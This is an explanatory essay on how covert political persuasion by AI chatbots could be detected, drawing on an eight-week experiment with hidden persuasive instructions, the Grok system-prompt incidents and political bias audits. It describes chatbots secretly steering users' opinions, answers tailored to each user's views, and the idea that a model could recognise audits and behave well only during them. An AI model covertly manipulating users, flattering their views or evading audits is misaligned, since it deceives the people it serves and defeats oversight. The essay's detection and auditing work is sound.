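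An archive of original recordings is also safer than an archive of transcripts. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" became suspiciously common in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription software. They avoided the problem by transcribing every podcast with the same program. Investigators need access to old chatbots too, since someone who tested only GPT-5 would conclude that "delve" had nothing to do with OpenAI's models.

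An operator could easily conceal such a trace by telling a model to avoid every published marker, or to change the words it overuses each month. Investigators who later learned which words to look for could still reconstruct what had happened from recorded speech, but they would be late. Even with all four advantages, the first version of the podcast study appeared 22 months after ChatGPT's release.

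### From words to beliefs

People can pick up the word "delve" without changing their opinions. Bekkerman and colleagues' results suggest that vocabulary can change a great deal while other trends continue. Most of the trends they tracked in scientific papers, including the range of topics, continued after 2022 much as before. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike, but much of that came from standard statements about licences and authors' roles. After the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, the range of topics looked much steadier.

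Experiments with writing assistants have measured beliefs directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant configured to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

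In two later experiments with 2,582 people in total, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave people biased autocomplete suggestions as they wrote about public issues (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The attitudes people expressed afterwards moved towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made little difference.

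Half a point is a large shift for one writing task. But both teams asked for participants' opinions right after the task, when participants may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just written, so the teams couldn't tell a temporary change of answer from a lasting one. The researchers also biased the assistants on purpose. So the experiments show that an assistant can change what people say they believe, but not that ordinary assistants have moved public opinion.

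The spread of "delve" also shows why analysts should not infer beliefs directly from text. If an assistant shifts what people write more than what they believe, an analyst who scores their posts will overestimate the change in opinion. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies a related problem, how AI help systematically changes the way readers perceive a writer's opinions. An analyst could reduce such distortion by asking people for their views in person, without an assistant.

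### A marker for arguments

An unusual reason would be more informative than an unusual word. Suppose a popular chatbot in Country B often defends the meat tax by comparing it to the deposit on a glass bottle, a comparison few people there have ever made. If the comparison started turning up in phone-in programmes, council meetings and interviews, among people who could not name a common source for it, investigators would have a trace closer to opinion than "delve" is. Unlike a general decline in the diversity of ideas in chatbot conversations, it would also point to a particular source.

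They could look for such a marker in much the same way as Yakura and colleagues looked for words:

1. Ask the chatbot many times for reasons for and against the tax, and collect the reasons people gave before the chatbot existed.
2. Pick out reasons that the chatbot gives far more often than people did. If the bottle comparison appears in 10 per cent of its answers and 0.2 per cent of the older human ones, its odds are about 55 times as high.
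3. Search recordings of unscripted speech for the reason itself, however people phrase it.
4. Build a synthetic control from reasons that the chatbot does not favour, and test whether the marker rises above it.
5. Look for an open source, such as a speech, a news story or a campaign leaflet.

The last step matters most for avoiding false alarms. People often repeat a good argument without remembering where they heard it, and two people can think of the same one independently. A pair of unrelated arguments would therefore be stronger evidence than either alone. Marker words already appear together in this way. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that 59.3 per cent of biomedical papers containing "delve" in 2024 also contained "underscore", compared with 1.3 per cent in 2022. If people who used the bottle comparison also tended to use the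 chatbot's odd argument about school meals, chance would be a poor explanation, though a popular podcast that had used both arguments could still explain the overlap well.

The search would need about 39,000 independent spoken statements about the tax from before the change, and as many from after it, to detect a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent with 80 per cent power. A pollster who asked 1,000 people a month to explain their views would take more than three years to collect each set.

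An argument marker would still be detectable after rewording, unlike copied text. But an operator could avoid leaving one by using only arguments that were already common, or by giving each person a different reason. People can also repeat an argument without being convinced by it, or change their minds without repeating the argument that convinced them. To link the marker to changes in opinion, researchers would have to record the same people's reasons and views several times, starting before the argument spread.

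## Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla recorded the same people's opinions before, during and after they used a chatbot with hidden instructions to change those opinions. Their field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, is the most direct test so far of slow, concealed persuasion by AI. The researchers wrote the instructions and randomly chose whose chatbot would have them, so neither the users' existing views nor the news should explain a difference between the groups.

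### One extra instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined. The researchers had built a chatbot service on two language models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with the usual features, such as web search and voice. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to it. They were paid to complete weekly tasks such as planning a trip, and their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

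On 4 August they randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- The covert group (1,422 people) used a version with one extra instruction, to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income.
- The control group (1,106) used the ordinary version.
- The open group (632) also used the ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

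Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. Velez and colleagues chose it to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Because American politicians seldom discuss UBI, many people probably didn't have fixed views on it. It also fits naturally into conversations about jobs or money. AI companies have a plausible motive for promoting it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

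The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, telling the model to raise UBI at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and to leave the subject alone if no opening arose. The treatment lasted eight weeks, and the researchers paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

### How seldom the subject came up

The researchers had expected the chatbot to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. They then gave all three groups a daily economics news story and some suggested questions about money, which gave the chatbot more chances to bring up UBI. By the end, it had mentioned UBI to 60 per cent of the covert group, in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. The researchers estimate that reaching 60 per cent would have taken another 11 weeks without these additions.

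The mentions were also short, with sentences naming UBI totalling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. When instructed to argue against UBI, the model often listed the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. On a stricter count, only 44 per cent of the covert group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

### One-tenth of the effect

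The researchers combined participants' answers to three questions about UBI into an index. They also turned one of the questions, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, into a hypothetical yes-or-no vote. The table shows that opinions moved towards whichever side the chatbot argued.

| | Effect on the index | 95% interval | Effect on the imaginary vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | 0.000 to 0.069 | 1 point |
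| The same, for those it reached | 0.068 SD | 0.000 to 0.136 | |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 | 21 points |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, which detects movement only in the intended direction (p = 0.025), but would have been borderline on an ordinary two-sided test. The one-point effect on the vote has an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

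The estimate for people reached by the covert persuasion uses the same kind of division that DellaVigna and Kaplan used for Fox News viewers. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share of people reached by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, or 0.068 with unrounded figures. This assumes that the instruction did nothing to people who never had such a conversation. Even among those it reached, covert persuasion had less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so the shortage of opportunities to persuade explains only part of the gap.

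The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Velez and colleagues suspect that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a long conversation full of facts.

Timing probably exaggerates the contrast between the open and covert groups. People in the open group answered the survey straight after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among participants whose chats gave the chatbot an opening to raise UBI within 24 hours of the survey, and 0.059 SD among those whose chats did so in the previous week. These participants were not randomly selected, so the figures are only suggestive.

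### Two directions at once

The chatbot argued for UBI with people who had opposed it and against UBI with people who had supported it. The researchers assigned the few neutral participants a side at random. They counted movement in either direction as persuasion, so 0.034 SD does not measure how far public opinion would shift.

| | Chatbot argued for UBI | Chatbot argued against UBI |
|---|---|---|
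| People in the covert group | 519 | 903 |
| Share who encountered the subject | 65% | 56% |
| Conversations mentioning UBI, per person | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.057 SD | 0.022 SD |
| Effect of one open conversation | 0.22 SD | 0.42 SD |

In the group's average opinion, the two movements largely cancel. If the neutral participants moved like the others on their side, the net change was

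(519 × 0.057 − 903 × 0.022) / 1,422 = 0.007 SD towards UBI.

A pollster who compared the average opinion of users and non-users would need more than 300,000 people in each group to detect a shift that small. Interviewing the same people twice would still require a comparison group, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway.

A real campaign would presumably push everyone the same way. For a campaign in favour of UBI, the more relevant estimate is the 0.057 SD among opponents. Nobody measured what the same arguments do to people who already agree with them. If the arguments have no effect on those people, average opinion among the chatbot's users would rise by about 0.02 SD, because fewer than half of the participants were opponents or neutral.

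The researchers compared the two directions only after seeing the data, and a rough calculation suggests that the gap between 0.057 and 0.022 could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, the most likely reason is that the chatbot could covertly include an argument for UBI more easily than one against it. Supporters do not seem to have been harder to persuade, since the open conversation shifted their opinions more than it shifted opponents' opinions.

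### How many people a survey would need

Suppose an investigator suspects a chatbot and can survey two groups, one that used it and one that did not, which would otherwise hold the same opinions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations with a 5 per cent test, each group must contain

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people.

The numbers in brackets are those used for the monthly polls, and the 2 allows for sampling error in both groups. For the covert effect, this gives

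2 × 7.84 / 0.034² = 15.68 / 0.001156 ≈ 13,600 people in each group.

Velez and colleagues found the effect with 2,566 people in total, mainly because they had asked each person about UBI several times before the treatment began. Most of the variation in a survey consists of lasting differences between people. Someone who strongly opposed UBI in July will probably oppose it in September, and an analyst who knows the July answer can subtract that prediction and study only what is left. The required number falls in proportion:

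people per group = 13,600 × share of the variation that earlier answers do not predict.

The experiment's standard error indicates that about a fifth of the variance in later answers remained after accounting for earlier ones. Without earlier answers, the standard error of a comparison between the 1,154 people in the covert group and the 1,412 others would have been √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) = 0.040 SD. The reported standard error is 0.018 SD, and (0.018 / 0.040)² is about 0.2.

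| Earlier answers available | Variation left to explain | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13,600 |
| One, with a correlation of 0.7 | 51% | 6,900 |
| Several, as in the experiment | about 20% | about 2,700 |

By this standard, the experiment was too small. With the researchers' one-sided test, it had about a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Repeating it with 2,700 people in each group would require more than ten million invitations at the same response rate.

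An outside investigator would also have to know which opinion to ask about. Testing 200 issues at once would require a stricter threshold, raising the required sample from 2,700 to about 7,000 people per group. Outsiders cannot randomly assign a company's customers to an altered or unaltered chatbot, but they could pay volunteers to use one of two companies' assistants, assigned at random, and compare how their opinions change. That would reveal a difference between the two products without access to their instructions, unless both pushed opinions in the same direction.

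If 40 per cent of adults used such a chatbot and it moved them all one point in the same direction, the national figure would move by only 0.4 points. A pollster would have to interview about 245,000 people in each of two ordinary polls to detect that change. Yet a gain of 0.4 points in eight weeks is slightly faster than Country B's campaign, which would add about 0.3 in the same time. The researchers fairly call the effect small compared with that of an open conversation, but it could satisfy someone planning a five-year campaign if the gains accumulated.

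### Whether the gains add up

Participants answered one UBI question in each of seven weekly surveys during the treatment. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with none distinguishable from zero and no obvious upward trend. But each estimate had a margin of error of about ±0.035 SD, as large as the final effect, and two thirds of the covert group had not encountered the subject after five weeks, so a gradual rise could have gone undetected.

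An earlier test on the same participants suggests that these shifts in opinion fade. For nine days in July, half of them used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half used one that gave a balanced account. The researchers paid everyone to discuss the subject, so the chatbot had many chances to make its argument. Opinions in the first group were 0.17 SD more favourable than in the second during the test, 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.06 SD after eight weeks. After about nine weeks the difference was 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero.

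By this evidence, about two thirds of a gain disappears within eight weeks. If a national campaign added 0.4 points every eight weeks and lost two thirds of its accumulated gain in the same time, its total gain would be 0.4 points after eight weeks, 0.53 after sixteen and 0.58 after twenty-four, and would level off at 0.6. Without fading, it would gain 13 points in five years. A slow campaign's success therefore depends more on how long a change lasts than on how large it is at first.

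Nobody knows how quickly the covert UBI effect fades. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure this with a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. Repetition over years might also produce a lasting change in opinion, even though nine days of conversations about social media did not.

### Users became suspicious

The covert instruction had a clearer effect on what people thought of the chatbot than on what they thought of UBI. Compared with the control group, the covert group was 0.13 SD more likely to say that the service was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to say that it felt biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing both to recommend it to a friend and to keep using it.

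These differences were only just statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several questions, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. Trust in the service did not fall measurably, and the covert group sent about as many messages as the others. Being paid for ten conversations a week may have kept dissatisfied people from leaving.

User ratings could therefore serve as a warning signal. By the same formula as before, detecting a difference of 0.12 SD takes about 1,100 people in each group without any earlier answers, compared with 13,600 for the change in opinion. Investigators could ask users whether the chatbot feels biased without having to guess which issue a campaign was about. A company running a covert campaign would also see its ratings fall and might lose customers. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*,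 DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased, so suspicion may also weaken the campaign.

Everyone in the covert group who had an opinion on UBI heard arguments against their own view, which is when people are most likely to notice bias. In a campaign that pushed everyone towards UBI, supporters might notice nothing, and the average rating would fall less. Investigators should therefore look at the ratings of supporters and opponents separately. If only the opponents of one policy began to find a chatbot biased, that would also suggest which policy to examine.

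It would also raise false alarms. People may call an honest chatbot biased when it contradicts them, and a news story about the company's owner could lower the chatbot's ratings overnight. A patient operator could also test many versions of the instruction on small groups of users and keep the one that lowered the ratings least. The experiment offers some reassurance about that tactic, because the covert instruction was not much harder to notice relative to how far it moved opinion. The open conversation raised the feeling of being persuaded by 1.55 SD and moved opinion by 0.36, a ratio of about 4.3. The covert instruction's ratio was about 3.8, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

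### Open persuasion and ordinary conversation

Much of the concern about persuasive chatbots comes from studies in which participants are certain to have the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, although the claims became less accurate as their number grew. According to *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026), the density of information explained 44 per cent of the persuasive impact, which is consistent with a 54-word aside having a weak effect.

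A second study, in *Nature*, looked at real elections. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional video advertisements. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts reached about 10 points. David Rand, an author of both studies, thinks American voters moved less because they had already heard more about the candidates. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

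Models have since become better persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations and found the AI systems reliably more persuasive. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity. The experts could match an AI system only after coaching and when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length.

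Such conversations are rare in everyday use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics or social issues, broadly defined, 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. At ten conversations a week, a typical user would discuss an election about once in 20 weeks. The share was similar on the experimental service, where 0.74 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms.

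Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* gives a narrower count, covering only conversations mainly about politics. In April and May 2026, these made up about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude, the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 per cent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of conversations that were political rose by about a fifth in states that held primary elections in May, compared with states that voted later.

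The general election brought a much larger rise. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. September's averages therefore understate the opportunity for persuasion when it could change a result.

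### How far the reassurance goes

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. To have more effect, the chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would be more likely to notice. Outsiders can also check a chatbot's answers directly. The researchers expect even smaller effects on issues where opinions are firmer. Their payments and added features also probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade than ordinary use would.

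Others had made a similar case from the lack of visible results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argued that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the studies imply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, went further and found no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside experiments. This is a good argument against large, sudden effects, but a weak one against a shift of 0.4 points, which polls would miss.

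The experiment was narrow. It tested one cautious instruction on one issue for eight weeks, and used no model specially trained to persuade. The participants had known the service for only four weeks before the treatment, and they had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material, which could have made them wary. They were also more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

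Training that only made each remark more convincing might not increase the covert effect much. The largest gain from training that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found would raise it from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD. The effect could grow more if the model were trained to notice more chances to persuade or to steer conversations towards them, or if it drew on biased sources when it searched the web.

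Covert persuasion may be easier in minor elections than on UBI. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide how to vote in judicial elections and local ballot measures. A covertly instructed chatbot would not need to steer these users toward the subject, because they have already raised it. Many of them will have heard few competing arguments, and they have less reason to suspect bias in an answer they asked for. No experiment has tested covert persuasion in that setting.

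## Grok and the X feed: checking the source instead of the public

Investigators can question a chatbot thousands of times a day, so they may be able to measure a bias in its answers long before they can measure it in its users' opinions. In the best-known case, users noticed without any formal test. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social media platform X, began answering unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this happened when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. In Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide'?* (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck describes getting the same response to a photo from a dog show.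 She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and made a mistake that caused it to come up far too often.

xAI later said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before every conversation, at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, with first documenting the behaviour, on the same day. The replies stopped within hours, and somebody deleted many of them. Late on Thursday xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", without naming the person responsible. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees changing them without review and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

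Published prompts do not reveal everything that shapes a chatbot's answers. In February 2025, users found an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee and removed the instruction. But The Decoder reports that in tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could have softened the answers without changing the prompt.

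People noticed the May change within a day because it was blunt and Grok posts many of its replies in public. If the instruction had only put one side's arguments first, and only in private conversations about South Africa, each answer would have looked reasonable.

### Asking the same questions of every version

A slight, consistent tilt shows only when someone compares many answers. In a repeated audit, investigators put a fixed set of prompts to each new version of a chatbot and check whether the answers change:

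1. Write prompts of several kinds, including direct questions, requests for arguments on each side, and everyday requests in which a political subject might come up.
2. Put each prompt to the chatbot many times, because its answers vary, and save every answer.
3. Score each answer for stance (which side it favours), emphasis (which arguments come first and how much space they get) and sources (which ones it cites).
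4. Compare the scores with those of earlier versions and of other companies' chatbots.

Suppose the old version of Country B's most popular chatbot put an argument for the meat tax first in 50 per cent of its answers, and the new version does so in 52 per cent. By the formula used for surveys, an auditor needs about 9,800 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Software can collect that many in a day. The answers should come from many different prompts, because thousands of replies to one question would show only how the chatbot handles that question.

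Everyday requests matter because a covert instruction may change only how often a chatbot raises a subject. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment raised basic income in 3.4 per cent of conversations. If another chatbot's mentions of the meat tax rose from 1 per cent of ordinary conversations to that rate, comparing about 600 conversations with each version would probably reveal the change.

Scoring the sources a model consults can reveal influences that scoring its stance does not. Space Daily reports that Grok 4 reviewed Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Palestine. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions, so an auditor with a short list of prompts could easily have missed this.

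*The New York Times* ran a repeated audit of Grok in the summer of 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters recreated Grok's earlier behaviour by asking it 41 political questions from NORC under each system prompt xAI had used since May. In May, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. In July, after xAI had told it to be "politically incorrect", it named the left. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the instructions caused the difference.

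By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). If 22 had moved right and 14 left, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. The tally alone is weak evidence of a general shift to the right. The evidence for such a shift comes from the wording of the instructions and the individual answers, and a quieter campaign might not have left either kind of evidence.

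### What recent audits found

Companies also audit themselves. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an automated test of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models* reports that OpenAI wrote 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative, and checked the answers for five faults, such as dismissing the user's view or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than earlier models, and OpenAI found political bias in fewer than 0.01 per cent of real replies. A grader can see these faults in a single reply, but a chatbot that put one side first slightly too often might commit none of them.

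Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether six models treated both sides equally well when asked to argue opposing sides of the same issues. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Such scores have commercial consequences. Fortune (2025) notes that AI companies faced new procurement rules from the Trump administration and complaints of bias that could become business risks.

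Academic audits mostly find that models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played scenarios and found that seven leaned left. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right on average, but its answers varied so much between scenarios that the lean could be due to chance.

The largest recent audits suggest that a single average is the wrong measure. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity over several turns of small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and moved towards each user's view. Gemma, an open model from Google, refused everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 per cent of its answers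 to everyone else. An auditor who scored refusals as neutral would have placed Gemma and Claude near the centre and missed the difference between them.

All six systems readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so they could adapt to a user's opinion even though they held back on abortion. On climate change, five systems gave the scientific consensus to nearly every user they answered, while Grok 4.3 sided with sceptics in about a quarter of its answers to them.

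### How a tilt could pass an audit

Personalised answers can hide a change between versions as well as a difference between users. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 and compared them with Grok 4.3's answers in July, using a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). With refusals scored at 5, the average barely moved, from 5.10 to 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3's answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, while it still agreed with conservatives. Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended this change. Nobody could query Grok 3 by the time of the study, so the comparison depended on the saved conversations.

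Models' answers to political tests also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only what the asker said about themselves. On 500 questions that divide the American parties, when the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less.

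Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models already assume a left-leaning asker. When asked who was likely to be posing such questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of replies, often citing the multiple-choice format. This is harmless if the models are only being agreeable, but a model or company trying to hide something could use the same cues to behave well during audits. Adding small talk, as Timoneda does, makes a test harder to recognise. Auditors could disguise their tests further by replaying real conversations donated by volunteers.

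Auditors use other models to score answers because there are tens of thousands, too many to read by hand, and the choice of grader affects the result. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, the largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them had not done what the user asked. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that a Gemini model graded 14.5 per cent of answers as not even-handed, while an OpenAI model gave a lower figure. The researchers checked 12 disagreements by hand and sided with Gemini in 11. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) also found that the choice of grader materially changed the results, and it recommends a varied panel of graders. In that study, Grok itself rated Grokipedia, an encyclopedia it had written, as less neutral than Wikipedia.

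An auditor watching for drift can keep the same grader throughout, so that any constant error cancels out when scores are compared, as it does in a series of polls. If the grader has to change, the auditor should rescore all the saved answers with the new one, because an update to the grader could otherwise be mistaken for an update to the chatbot.

For the same reason, disagreements over neutrality are less damaging. Llama 4 came last for even-handedness in Anthropic's audit. Yet in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, a version of Llama 4 was the closest of six models to the centre on the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well to the left. Treating both sides equally well and giving centrist answers are different goals, and people can reasonably prefer either. An auditor can detect that a chatbot has moved on either measure since last year without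 choosing between them. But an audit of change will miss a tilt that was already present in the first version tested.

A chatbot's answers can also change because outsiders have changed the text it draws on. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of a Denver transit district who found that chatbots did not recognise the office. The candidate arranged profiles on Ballotpedia, an election information site, for everyone in the race, including opponents. A political consultant in the same report advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia and Reddit, and in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. This is open campaigning, but the Country B ministry could plant pages about the meat tax in the same way, and an auditor might then blame the chatbot's maker. Running the audit with web search on and off would help to identify the source. A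 tilt that disappears without search probably comes from the retrieved pages, while one that remains comes from the model or its instructions, though the ministry's pages could also have got into the training data.

### The feed experiment on X

An audit can show only that a source is tilted. To find out whether the tilt changes anyone's opinion, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of the source, instead of waiting for access to vary on its own, as it did with Fox News.

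In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds, which made it possible to test the algorithm's effects. The chronological feed showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study, which was run without X's involvement.

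About three quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, so the design contained two experiments. Some chronological users switched the algorithm on in one, and some algorithmic users switched it off in the other. Each figure below compares people told to switch with people told not to.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
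| Call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Hold a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | −7.4 points | +0.8 |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

All of the changes in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. Across all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, more than three times the covert chatbot's effect on opinion about basic income. It did not measurably change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

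Data from a browser extension that recorded participants' feeds helps to explain the result. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. People who switched the algorithm on also began following more conservative activists. In a chronological feed, those people would see 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would not have removed all of its influence, because the new accounts would have stayed in the feed.

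This may be a small-scale case of lock-in, but the experiment did not test that directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had mostly been using it since before the study began, and they may have differed from chronological users in ways the researchers did not record. Results were similar after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and other known differences. The estimate for switching off was precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the 0.12 SD gain, at least within seven weeks.

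The result also doesn't show that anyone at X wanted to move opinion. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. Software that promotes whatever gets the most reactions could produce this tilt without anyone intending it.

### Keeping some users on an older version

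A chatbot's provider could run a similar experiment continuously. Before releasing a new version, it would pick 1 per cent of its users at random and leave them on the old one. It would then survey both groups every few months on a wide range of issues. Both groups chose the same product, live through the same events and have similar friends, so any difference in how their opinions change must come from the new version or from chance. Random selection balances even the traits that nobody recorded, which studies of friends can't account for.

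The held-back group should stay on the same old version for years. Suppose a company releases five versions in a row, and each moves its users' opinions by 0.3 points. Detecting the change from one version to the next would take about 436,000 people in each group. After the fifth version, users' opinions would differ by 1.5 points from those of a group still on the version before all five, and detecting that gap would take about 17,400 people in each group. A company with ten million users could hold back 100,000 of them and would need about one in six of that group to answer.

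The results from X suggest that the company should keep some users on the old version when it releases a new one, rather than switch them back later. If the new version had already changed its users' opinions or habits, returning some of them to the old one might make no difference, and the company would wrongly conclude that the new version was harmless. A study that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election may have had this problem. It took some Facebook and Instagram users off the algorithmic feed and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that this does not rule out an effect when people first encountered the algorithm.

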